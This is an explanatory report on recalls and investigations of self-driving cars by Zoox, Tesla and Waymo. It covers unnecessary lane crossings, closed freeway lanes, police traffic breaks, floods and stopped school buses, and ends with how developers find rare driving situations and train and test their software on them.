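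A late change of route also leaves a car too little time to change lanes, even where the lane markings are perfect. Navigation software may change the route because of a traffic report, a closed street or a passenger's new destination. If the car is travelling at 25 mph in the right-hand lane and the new instruction is to turn left in 50 m, it has about four and a half seconds. A lane change started at that point would end in the junction. The simplest remedy is for the car to ignore instructions that arrive too late and wait for the next turn, as a sensible driver does when a passenger gives directions at the last moment.

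Wide turns have more to do with geometry. A car's rear wheels follow a tighter curve than its front wheels. With 3 m between the axles and the front wheels on an arc of 8 m radius, the rear wheels run about 0.6 m further in. To keep them off the kerb on a right turn, the driver has to swing the front of the car out by that much. A car 2 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has 1.5 m to spare. After 0.6 m for the rear wheels and 0.5 m of clearance at the kerb, 0.4 m remains. If the software requires another 0.5 m of clearance from a van parked near the corner, the car will cross the centre line unless it slows down and leaves less clearance.

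Cones and closed lanes add another difficulty, because the painted line and the correct path then disagree on purpose.

### Looking for these errors in California's test records

California's disengagement reports may include real cases, but a reader can identify a bad pass only if the company chose to mention it when describing the disengagement. Companies filed the reports on a California DMV form, the *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement*, which had one row for each disengagement. The form had columns for who started the disengagement, the type of road (including street, rural road, highway and freeway) and a short description of what caused it, but no column for the manoeuvre.

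The descriptions in disengagement reports are often too vague to show which maneuver went wrong. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet quotes a Waymo filing that attributed many disengagements to an "unwanted maneuver of the vehicle that was undesirable under the circumstances." That phrase could cover pulling out round a queue, turning from the wrong lane or braking for no reason. Apple's filing was vaguer still, with entries such as "manual takeover" and "controls." Delphi's early filing was more useful because its reasons included poor lane markings and lane changes in heavy traffic. But "poor lane markings" doesn't describe the street layout or show whether the car had left its lane or the test driver only feared that it would.

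Researchers have disagreed about whether disengagement reports contain enough text to analyse. *Crash Themes in Automated Vehicles* (2020) used 114 crash reports instead, because the disengagement reports lacked free-form narratives. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, applied a pre-trained language model to the disengagement reports from 2014 to 2020 to extract a cause and an effect from the entries. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, grouped the 2023 descriptions by similarity and then labelled each group by hand. These two later studies suggest that the descriptions contain enough detail to sort disengagements into broad causes, but reconstructing a manoeuvre would take much more.

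The U.S. Department of Transportation found that the leading causes of takeovers started by the human driver included map discrepancies, misjudged movements of other road users and faulty motion planning. These broad causes give some indication of where passes go wrong. Pulling out round a queue that the car expected to stay put is a misjudged movement, and swinging too wide on a turn is faulty planning. But braking late for a cyclist also falls under one of these causes, so they can't show how many takeovers involved a pass or a wrong lane.

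*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) classified more than 2,500 disengagements from the 2021 reports, but the descriptions were often ambiguous because companies gave different amounts of detail. The researchers therefore also watched videos of road tests. For each takeover, they imagined how the scene would have continued if nobody had intervened, and judged how serious the outcome would have been. These ratings are the viewers' judgements, but the videos at least show which lane the car was in.

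The same study separates these errors from faults, which a system can often detect itself. A car that mistakes a queue of traffic for a row of parked vehicles will usually pull out without warning the test driver, who has to notice the mistake from the car's movement.

### Zoox's 62 unnecessary lane crossings

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, documented such errors much more precisely when it recalled its software in December 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), the company's vehicles had crossed the lane line unnecessarily at or near intersections. The recall covered 332 vehicles, including both driverless robotaxis and converted cars that Zoox tested with a driver on board. All had run the affected software on public roads at some time between 13 March and 18 December 2025.

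The inquiry began after a robotaxi made a wide right turn on 26 August 2025, partly entered the opposing lane and stopped there for a time in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox then searched its field data for similar cases. By 5 December it had found 62 in which a vehicle partly or fully crossed a lane line unnecessarily, or about four a week. None led to a collision. Zoox said the safety risk was that a vehicle might stop in front of oncoming traffic and an approaching driver might not notice it or react.

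Zoox named three root causes, though it introduced them with the word "including", so there may have been others:

- mislabelled double-parked vehicles
- unexpected changes of route
- poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic in intersections

The item on double-parked vehicles could mean that the software labelled queuing vehicles as double-parked, or that it gave double-parked vehicles some other label. The first reading would explain the crossings better, because the car would pull out to pass vehicles it should have waited behind. If the software had mistaken a double-parked van for part of a queue, the car would more likely have stayed in its lane.

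The attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic show how a car can make a mistake while trying to follow a rule. Drivers should not stop in the middle of a junction, where they would block the cross street. If traffic ahead stops after the car has entered the junction, the car can stay there or look for a way out. If it crosses the centre line to get out, it clears the cross street but obstructs oncoming traffic. Zoox described these attempts as poorly executed, which suggests that it thought the car had the right aim but steered badly.

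Zoox's single entry in the recall register covered at least three separate software problems: a wrong label, a late instruction and a badly planned escape. Each led a vehicle to cross a line near a junction, and Zoox needed more than one repair. An update on 7 November dealt with some of the events. Engineers developed and checked another between 8 and 18 December, and Zoox installed it on every affected vehicle in public use on 19 December, almost four months after the wide turn.

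The filing does not break down the 62 crossings by cause or give the miles driven, so nobody outside Zoox can calculate a rate or tell how much double-parked vehicles contributed. Zoox submitted it and declared the recall complete three days after the last update, too early to establish whether the crossings had stopped. However, the company found and counted the crossings itself, and it called the behaviour a defect before anyone had been hurt.

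### Tesla's FSD and the allegations about lanes

NHTSA is also investigating wrong-lane driving by Tesla's FSD, a supervised driver-assistance system of the kind that California's disengagement reports left out. The cases are allegations, mainly from drivers' complaints, with some from crash reports and press articles.

NHTSA opened the investigation, PE25012, on 7 October 2025, and it covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. In the agency's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the allegations about lanes fall into two groups. The crash reports in the table are those that companies must file under a federal order on crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance.

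| Alleged lane error | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering an opposing lane or trying to enter a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The opposing-lane reports describe cars that entered the wrong side of the road during or after a turn, crossed a double yellow line while going straight, or tried to turn into a road despite wrong-way signs. NHTSA does not say how many, if any, began as an attempt to pass another vehicle. It also warns that the numbers are not cumulative, because some complaints allege more than one kind of failure, so the rows cannot be added to get 33 separate lane errors.

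Drivers also complained that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do, and in some incidents the car appeared to move into an opposing lane with little chance for the driver to intervene. As a rough example, a car 2 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.75 m between its side and the line. In an unhurried lane change, it might move sideways at 0.75 m per second and reach the line in one second. A driver who takes a second and a half to notice and correct the steering will already be nearly 40 cm into the opposing lane. Even an attentive driver may therefore be unable to prevent the traffic violation, though they can still prevent a crash if the opposing lane is empty.

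This is why NHTSA is looking at whether drivers have a chance to correct the car's errors, as well as at the errors themselves. Tesla's position that the driver must supervise at all times settles who is legally responsible, but it doesn't show whether people can supervise a manoeuvre they don't expect. We can't tell from the complaints alone, because drivers who caught the mistake easily had less reason to complain.

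NHTSA separately counts reports of Teslas failing to obey red lights, which are not evidence about lane choice. It had 18 complaints and one media report of FSD failing to stay stopped, stop fully, or detect or display the signal correctly. In six further crash reports, a Tesla with FSD engaged entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of those crashes caused injuries. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA thought the problem might be repeatable. The agency understood that Tesla had since taken action there.

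The totals for the whole investigation mix all these categories. At the start, NHTSA listed 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 people injured and none killed. Eight weeks later, on 3 December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) put the count at 80: 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. The letter did not split the new cases by type, so the growth could have come mostly from red-light cases. Some of it may also reflect publicity, since news of an investigation prompts people to report incidents from months before. The investigation covered nearly 2.9 million cars, but without a figure for the miles they had driven on FSD, neither total shows how often the errors occurred.

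In the letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the missing mileage figures by month, with miles driven on FSD listed separately. For each crash, it asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation. The timeline had to show what the system perceived of signals, signs and lane markings, whether that was accurate, and whether it conflicted with the map. NHTSA also asked how FSD handles such conflicts in general and whether an attentive driver could have intervened. Full answers would let investigators distinguish a car that failed to detect a turn arrow from one that detected the arrow but went straight. The agency also added violations of signals and markings at railway crossings to its list of possible violations.

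Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but NHTSA extended the deadline for many of them. It first gave Tesla until 23 February for the mileage data (NHTSA, 2026), then until 9 March for the recorded data and video of the incidents (NHTSA, 2026). On 4 March, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the deadline for answers about Tesla's own tests and software changes to 13 April. Another NHTSA memo with the same title, dated 20 March, gave Tesla until 17 April to complete its account of the crashes.

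As far as public records show, PE25012 was still a preliminary evaluation in autumn 2026 and had led to no defect finding or recall. NHTSA did upgrade a separate investigation of FSD, opened in October 2024, to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage that can lead to a recall request. That investigation concerns how the system performs in reduced visibility, and NHTSA listed nine incidents in it, one of them fatal.

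## Why do closed lanes, hand signals, floods and school buses defeat self-driving cars?

Zoox's cars crossed painted lines that they should have stayed behind. At a closed lane, however, a car has to follow cones instead of the painted lines, just as it has to follow a police officer's hand signals instead of a traffic light. Deep water makes an ordinary street impassable, and drivers must wait for a school bus with its stop arm out even if the lane beside it is empty. Waymo's cars failed in all four situations in 2025 and 2026, and the company described the failures to NHTSA in several recall filings.

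The filings are short, and Waymo wrote them itself, so outsiders can't easily check the causes it gives. But they separate what a car detected from what its software did next, which roadside video can't do. In several cases the car detected the water, the officer or the bus and slowed or stopped for it, but then drove on.

### Driving between the cones

In the first freeway failures of 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a freeway construction zone on 11 April, and five more such entries followed on 19 April. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars had not recognized the signs. It restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to improve the cars' awareness of closures. Road agencies had planned these closures, so an operator could in principle mark them on its maps and keep cars away, even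 if the software could not read the signs.

On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and into freeway lanes with ongoing construction. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade described a ride that month from San Mateo to San Francisco. He saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up. Police chased it before it left the freeway.

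A self-driving car with working sensors can still drive through a row of cones because most of the row is empty space. Cones 40 cm wide and 30 m apart block little more than 1 per cent of the line, so software that only checks whether a path is free of obstacles will find plenty of gaps. To treat the row as a barrier, as human drivers do, the software must also recognize that the cones belong together and that the row closes the lane behind it.

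Waymo gave two causes, joined by "and/or". The software had wrongly put the avoidance of other freeway hazards first, or it had failed to recognize the construction zone. A simple model shows how the two can combine. Suppose there is a hazard in the car's own lane, such as a truck drifting over the line, and an apparently free lane beyond the cones. The software compares two penalties:

the car enters the coned-off lane if p × C < H

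Here p is the software's estimate of the probability that the lane is closed, C is the penalty for driving in a closed lane, and H is the penalty for staying near the other hazard.

With C at 100 and H at 60, the car stays out only if the software puts the probability of a closure at 60 per cent or more. At 50 per cent it drives in, a mistake that better recognition would have prevented. If H is 120, the car drives in even when the software puts the probability at 100 per cent, so better recognition can't help and engineers have to change the priorities. The numbers are invented, and a trained network may contain nothing that corresponds to p or C, but any system that chooses between hazards has to weigh one against another in some way.

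Waymo's update in June addressed both causes. It improved recognition of construction zones, which raises p, and gave them more weight against other hazards, which raises C. It also made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one, which limits the harm if they have entered by mistake. Engineers can't set C as high as possible, because a car that gives too much weight to avoiding closed lanes may brake hard on an open freeway when a cone has fallen off a truck.

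The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo had restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, decided on the recall on 8 June, and installed the new software between 16 and 29 June. It told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the return to 29 July, starting in Phoenix. The two dates may refer to different things, such as driving without passengers and public rides.

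### Eleven more entries and California's order

After the update, Waymo reported eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which describes the company's second freeway recall, 26E086.

California's DMV singled out two incidents. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, said three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November and another tried to bypass Highway Patrol vehicles the next day, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The three cars were on US Route 101 near Burlingame. If all the dates are right, these three are among Waymo's first eight incidents, and another group of three followed four days later. But the DMV and Waymo may have given different dates for the same group.

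On 11 November the DMV used powers it had gained in April to bar Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department considered the earlier measures insufficient because the November incidents came after a previous restriction and the corrective actions that followed the May entries.

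The order became public on 17 November. By then Waymo had also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It filed the second freeway recall on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a remedy.

Waymo counted 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Freeway mileage for the two periods would show whether the rate per mile fell. The fleet grew in between, and Waymo added freeway trips in Austin in September, so the update may have helped somewhat. But a tenfold drop in the rate would have required the cars to drive about eight times as far on freeways in the second period.

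Waymo stresses that none of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury. This is only partly reassuring, because 11 is a small number. Even if one such incident in ten led to a crash, there would be about a 31 per cent chance of seeing no crashes in 11.

### A police car weaving across the lanes

The car that tried to pass the Highway Patrol on 6 November had met a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that, in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars join the freeway with their lights on and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap ahead of them where officers can remove debris or deal with an accident.

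On Interstate 280 in San Francisco, officers were holding back traffic so that debris could be removed from the road. In a video, the Waymo car overtakes the waiting vehicles at speed and tries to pass the police as well, using its turn signal at one point. Several officers had to block the car with their cruisers before it stayed back, according to a Highway Patrol account relayed by Freedom Bunker. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes the footage as showing an officer swerve in front of the car to slow it down.

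One plausible explanation is that the software treated the patrol car as a slow vehicle to overtake. A patrol car weaving across four lanes leaves about three of them free at any moment, and the software could treat each free lane as a chance to pass. To recognize the instruction, it has to connect the flashing lights with a pattern of movement that takes many seconds to develop. The turn signal fits this explanation because it suggests an ordinary lane change. If the explanation is right, the sensors had detected the patrol car correctly.

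Waymo's June update had improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A traffic break usually has no cones or construction signs, so the improvement may never have been activated.

Hogan did not know what a traffic break was when he first encountered one in California. He slowed down and stayed behind the police officer, who was swerving with his lights on and clearly did not want to be passed. Hogan argues that driving is as much a social activity as a matter of rules, and he expects companies to solve such situations one at a time, "recall by recall". His own experience suggests that general understanding is more useful than a list of solved cases, because he responded correctly to a situation nobody had taught him. A car with that understanding would not need a separate fix for each new way police control traffic.

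### The officer who disappeared from view

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car crashed at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction appeared clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies attributes this account to Waymo's filing for recall 26E087, which covers 4,488 vehicles.

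The car had detected the officer and interpreted the signal correctly, but it failed to retain the instruction. A 12 m truck passing at 10 mph can hide a person standing on its far side for about three seconds. Driving software commonly keeps track of a pedestrian who steps behind a van by estimating her position. An officer's instruction needs a different kind of memory, because it holds until the officer gives another one, even if the officer is out of sight.

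The instruction may also have carried information that the car's sensors could not supply. An officer standing in the middle of a junction can often see past an obstruction that blocks a waiting driver's view. If the software disregards the instruction and relies on its own view, it loses that information and may not be able to tell an empty junction from one where something large is hiding the traffic.

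Engineers can't make the memory permanent either. The officer may walk away while a passing truck blocks the car's view, and a car that keeps waiting for a signal to go would block the junction indefinitely. It could look for other evidence that the instruction has ended, such as vehicles beside it moving off, or request remote assistance. If the software uses a time limit, a long one is safer, because a few unnecessary seconds of waiting do much less harm than a crash.

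Waymo began installing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. The filing followed on 19 November. According to AutoSpies, the delay was partly because NHTSA and Waymo were discussing how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car continued at reduced speed, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

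Waymo defined the defect as a failure to stop and limited it to faster roads, perhaps because stopping on such a road is also risky when a driver behind may not expect it. Slowing down is then a sensible first response. A car braking moderately needs about 53 m to stop from 40 mph but about 13 m from 20 mph, so a lower speed gives the software time to examine the water and still stop short of it.

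A self-driving car can drive slowly through a puddle, but slowing down doesn't make a flood safe to enter. At any speed, a car that weighs 2.2 tonnes and has an underside of about 8.5 square metres starts to float when the water reaches about 26 cm above its underside, if little has leaked in. A current can push it off the road in shallower water. Cameras and lidar can show where the water begins, but they generally can't measure its depth. If the software can't tell whether the water is shallow enough before the car reaches it, the car has to stop.

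Waymo first responded on the day of the incident by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when flooding was more likely. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May, and NHTSA told the company to amend its report to describe that remedy.

The restriction was not enough. In May, about two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, SFist (2026) reported. The restriction was meant for faster roads that might flood, so it depended on predicting which ones would. Suspending service across a city removes the need for that prediction, but it also means no passenger there can get a Waymo.

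Zoox reported a different problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which was that its software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. On 20 June 2026, one of its empty robotaxis drove into a fire scene that smoke had obscured and that had no cones around it. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox found no injuries and no similar event. It first strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires, then updated the software on all 105 affected vehicles on 15 July.

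### How an update made cars move for school buses

Waymo's school-bus failures of 2025 began with a feature meant to keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. If a Waymo car is blocking a bus that is about to pull out, the car should move. But when a school bus is loading children, the car has to stay where it is until the bus switches off its red lights and folds back its stop arm.

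According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature had existed for some time without causing this behaviour. A software release of 20 August 2025 then changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

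Suppose a car moves out of the way when its software estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that it is blocking a bus. If the old predictions gave 20 per cent for a bus with its red lights flashing, the car stayed where it was. If the new ones give 55 per cent, the car moves, although nobody has changed the rule or the threshold. The new predictions might even be better on average across all the vehicles the car meets. An engineer who examined only the predictions or only the rule could find nothing wrong.

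This makes updates hard to test. Many parts of a driving system use the same predictions, so changing them can affect every manoeuvre that depends on what somebody else will do. Koopman and his colleagues warned in 2019 that a repair could introduce a new fault, and the August release shows that a general improvement can too. To catch this fault before release, Waymo would have had to simulate an encounter with a stopped school bus using the new predictions, and run it long enough for the car to set off again.

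The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then continued before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo later identified this as the first known event of its kind. In October its engineers investigated why more cars were passing stopped buses and found the cause. On 30 October the company decided to install a fix outside its normal schedule, and all 3,067 affected vehicles had it by 17 November. The new software no longer ranks clearing the way above staying stopped for a school bus.

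Waymo linked 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November to the behaviour, and reported that it had caused no collisions. It argued that the system for detecting pedestrians and avoiding crashes kept working while a car passed a bus. That reduces the risk, but a child who runs out from in front of a bus may be hidden until the last moment, so the law requires drivers to wait rather than rely on braking in time.

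### Does the explanation fit Atlanta?

Atlanta Public Schools reported six incidents between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*. Software released on 20 August can't have caused an incident in May. According to Waymo's filing, its engineers were studying an increase in such events, which is consistent with earlier failures. The August change may therefore explain the increase that autumn but not the earlier incidents.

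The videos from Atlanta also raise doubts about Waymo's explanation. In at least three of the six incidents, a Waymo car crossed a double yellow line to go around the bus. A car waiting behind a bus isn't blocking it, so going around the bus wouldn't clear a path unless another priority vehicle was waiting to get through. The manoeuvre looks more like passing a double-parked van. In the other incidents, the cars slowed or stopped briefly and then continued, which fits the explanation better.

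The 22 September case that prompted NHTSA's investigation is harder to classify. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that approached the right side of a bus from a side street and stopped. The car then steered around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. Since the car had stopped close to the bus's front corner, its software could have calculated that the car was blocking the bus. The software could also have treated the bus as an obstacle.

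The school districts in Atlanta and Austin had together reported 25 incidents by about 19 November, while Waymo attributed 12 citations to the August change. The other 13 incidents may have had the same cause, since not every incident necessarily led to a citation. But together with the incident in May, the difference suggests, as the videos do, that the fix addressed only part of the problem.

### School buses after the fix

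Axios reported that Austin's school district told NHTSA about five incidents in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The update reached the fleet gradually between 5 and 17 November, so some of those cars may still have been running the old version. But Wilkins, in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*, cites a report that the district logged at least one violation after 17 November, which is harder to explain that way.

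On 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars decided whether they could pass a stopped school bus, and what part remote assistance played. Less than six weeks later, on 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus because a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. A better rule about staying stopped would have helped only if the car had also rejected that answer. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, according to the NTSB, so human drivers evidently break this law too. Waymo had claimed that its November update made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. One bus stop can't settle that claim, because testing it requires knowing how often each group meets a stopped bus. NHTSA had asked Waymo for its cars' figure in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

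In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a company's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA noted that most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the update.

Cars kept passing stopped buses after the fix, and most of the incidents happened then, but the fix may still have reduced the rate because the cars had much more time to make the mistake afterwards. Suppose that all the earlier incidents fell in the two months before the fix, when the fleet was driving 2 million miles a week. The following year included about nine months of school, and the fleet averaged perhaps 3 million miles a week. The cars would then have driven nearly seven times as far during school terms after the fix as before it. Even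 if the fix had cut incidents per mile by 80 per cent, more than half of them would still have come later.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, which implies that citations continued for some months after the update. The period without citations is some evidence of improvement because, although it includes the summer holidays, it also includes several months of school, when the fleet was driving more miles than ever.

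The strength of that evidence depends on how a city enforces the law. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arm. In Atlanta, officers who saw a driverless car break a traffic law had instructions to write a report instead of a citation, because the courts could not process citations against such cars. Police did mail Waymo notices of violation, each with a $1,000 fine. A count of citations could miss some incidents there, but NHTSA's query is likely to examine incidents whether or not they led to a citation.

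### Remedies that keep the car away

Companies responded to these failures in two ways. They changed the software, or they limited where and when the cars could drive.

| Recall | Problem | Vehicles | Restriction on driving | Software update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | School buses | 3,067 | None reported | 5–17 November 2025 |
| 26E026 | Floods | 3,791 | From 20 April 2026, on faster roads at risk of flooding | In development when Waymo filed the recall |
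| 26E035 | Freeway construction | 3,871 | From 19 May 2026, lifted gradually from 25 June | 16–29 June 2026 |
| 26E044 | Heavy smoke (Zoox) | 105 | July 2026, near active fires | 15 July 2026 |
| 26E086 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | From November 2026, on all freeways | In development in November 2026 |
| 26E087 | Officers directing traffic | 4,488 | None reported | Mid-September to 6 November 2026 |

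Restricting where cars drive takes less time than fixing their software. Waymo limited driving near possible floods on the same day that it lost the car in San Antonio, before its engineers could have designed and tested new software. A restriction also works when nobody yet understands the cause of a failure. A car that never enters a freeway can't drive into a closed freeway lane, whether it would have failed to recognize the closure or recognized it but prioritized something else.

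But a restriction only helps if the operator can tell in advance where the problem will arise. A company can exclude all freeways, planned roadworks have a schedule, and weather forecasts give some warning of floods. However, police may start directing traffic at any junction, and school buses stop on ordinary streets twice a day. Austin's school district did propose a restriction by time, asking Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Waymo refused the restriction, which would have kept its cars off the roads for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours.

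Restrictions also make a fleet's record harder to interpret. If Waymo reports no closed-lane entries on freeways for several months after November 2026, that will be because no driverless cars were there, so the figure won't show how good the software is. The DMV requires evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before they return to freeways. Waymo still sends cars out on freeways with test drivers and can gather some of that evidence there, but it will have to find enough closed lanes and traffic breaks to show that the cars now handle them.

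## How do developers find and train for rare situations, and how well does it work?

When test drivers don't encounter enough closed lanes or traffic breaks, a developer can search its fleet's existing recordings for more examples. In a repeated cycle, engineers find unusual moments, label them, look for similar ones, retrain the software, and test the new version on old cases before releasing it.

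### From a recorded drive to a new release

Suppose a self-driving car tries to overtake a patrol car that is running a traffic break. The software can flag the moment if the self-driving car brakes hard, requests remote assistance, or meets behaviour it had predicted to be very unlikely. A person or a model then labels what was happening and what the car should have done. A network learns little from one example, so engineers search the logs for other patrol cars weaving across lanes with their lights on. They add these recordings to the training data and retrain the network. Then they run the new version on the old recordings to check that it stays behind the patrol car and still handles the cases the previous version got right.

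Xu and colleagues describe how Waymo searches its driving logs for rare situations. Software had already labelled the logs with objects, their movements and the map, so engineers could write rules to find, for example, uniformed people directing traffic or detours around roadworks. They also used Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, to search for specific unusual objects.

The rules matched about 0.1 per cent of the miles, but that figure doesn't show how many rare scenes they missed. A rule about uniformed people can find an officer only if the labelling software recognized the officer. The search may therefore be weakest where the car's own perception is weak, although software that labels a recording afterwards can also use later frames, which the car didn't have at the time.

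Replaying a recorded drive becomes unrealistic when the new software acts differently from the old, because the recorded drivers don't react to the change. If the old version pulled out round a queue and the new one waits, a following driver who had an open road in the real drive runs into the back of the waiting car in the replay. Engineers then need simulated drivers who react, and the test's accuracy depends on how realistically those drivers behave.

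### Why rare examples are hard to learn from

A network learns through many small adjustments to its internal settings. For each training example, the training software calculates how to change the settings to do better on that example, then averages the results over a large batch. Liu and Feng (2022) explain in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that when nearly all the examples are uneventful, the average contains little information about the rare ones, and random variation can obscure it.

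Suppose raising one setting makes a car more cautious, and one example in 10,000 is critical, such as a near miss. Each example counts as +1 (more caution) or −1 (less). Uneventful examples split evenly between the two, while 80 per cent of critical ones are +1.

A batch of a million examples has about 100 critical ones, which add up to about +60. The uneventful examples add up to zero on average, but as with a million coin tosses, their sum is typically about 1,000 above or below that. The batch total therefore has the wrong sign about 48 per cent of the time. The critical examples alone total about 60, give or take 10, so the sign is almost never wrong. To get the same reliability with the uneventful examples included, engineers would need 10 billion examples instead of a million.

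Liu and Feng prove a general version. If critical examples make up a share ρ of the data, then

variance using all examples ≥ (1 ÷ ρ) × variance using only the critical ones

When ρ is one in 10,000, leaving out the uneventful examples cuts the variance at least 10,000-fold. The proof assumes that uneventful examples contribute nothing on average and that their individual effects are as large as those of critical ones. Liu and Feng consider the second assumption reasonable, especially at the start of training, when the network's settings are random. A network that already follows lanes well should get only small corrections from more lane-following. If each uneventful example in the batch above counted for 0.1 instead of 1, the total would be wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for a coin toss.

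As early as 2016, *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* warned that extremely improbable corner cases make the estimates used in learning very noisy and can lead to bad driving policies. It proposed leaving part of the driving task out of the learning and imposing fixed safety constraints instead.

Training only on critical moments requires a way to recognize them. Liu and Feng say that crashes alone are not enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing. Even a recording of a crash may contain a long stretch of ordinary driving that should be cut. When *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) trained a network only on the examples with the largest errors in each batch, the network drove significantly better in rare events but somewhat worse in common ones.

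### Making dangerous moments common in simulation

Rarity slows down testing for the same reason. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one encounter out of 100,000, and the car under test crashes in one in ten of those cut-ins. Engineers who simulate traffic at its natural frequencies need 100 million encounters to see 100 crashes. If they make the cut-in happen in one encounter out of ten, they need only 10,000 encounters. This makes the cut-in 10,000 times too common, so they count each crash as one ten-thousandth of a crash. Both methods give a rate of one crash per million encounters.

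This technique, importance sampling, is much older than self-driving cars. Liu and Feng point out that its errors can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most earlier tests used short scenes with few other road users. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained the simulated drivers around the car to choose when to do something dangerous. They removed uneventful moments from the training data to make it dense with informative ones, and reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) still cites dense reinforcement learning as evidence that learned tests can actively expose a car's failures.

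Speeding up the simulation doesn't correct errors in its inputs. If engineers assume that drivers cut in dangerously once in 100,000 encounters, but the real rate is once in 20,000, the estimated crash rate will be five times too low, however many simulations they run.

A search can also only vary what the simulator contains. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a learning program that could control the simulator's fog found that dense fog disabled a car's perception and stopped it mid-drive. To find the problem with yellow clothing that Koopman's team uncovered, the program would also have needed control over the pedestrians' clothes.

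### Scoring plans for rare scenes

WOD-E2E, the collection that Xu and colleagues mined from Waymo's logs, has become a common test for driving models. It has 4,021 scenes of 20 seconds each, filmed by eight cameras. Waymo withholds the last eight seconds of the 1,505 test scenes, so a model has to plan without data on what happened next.

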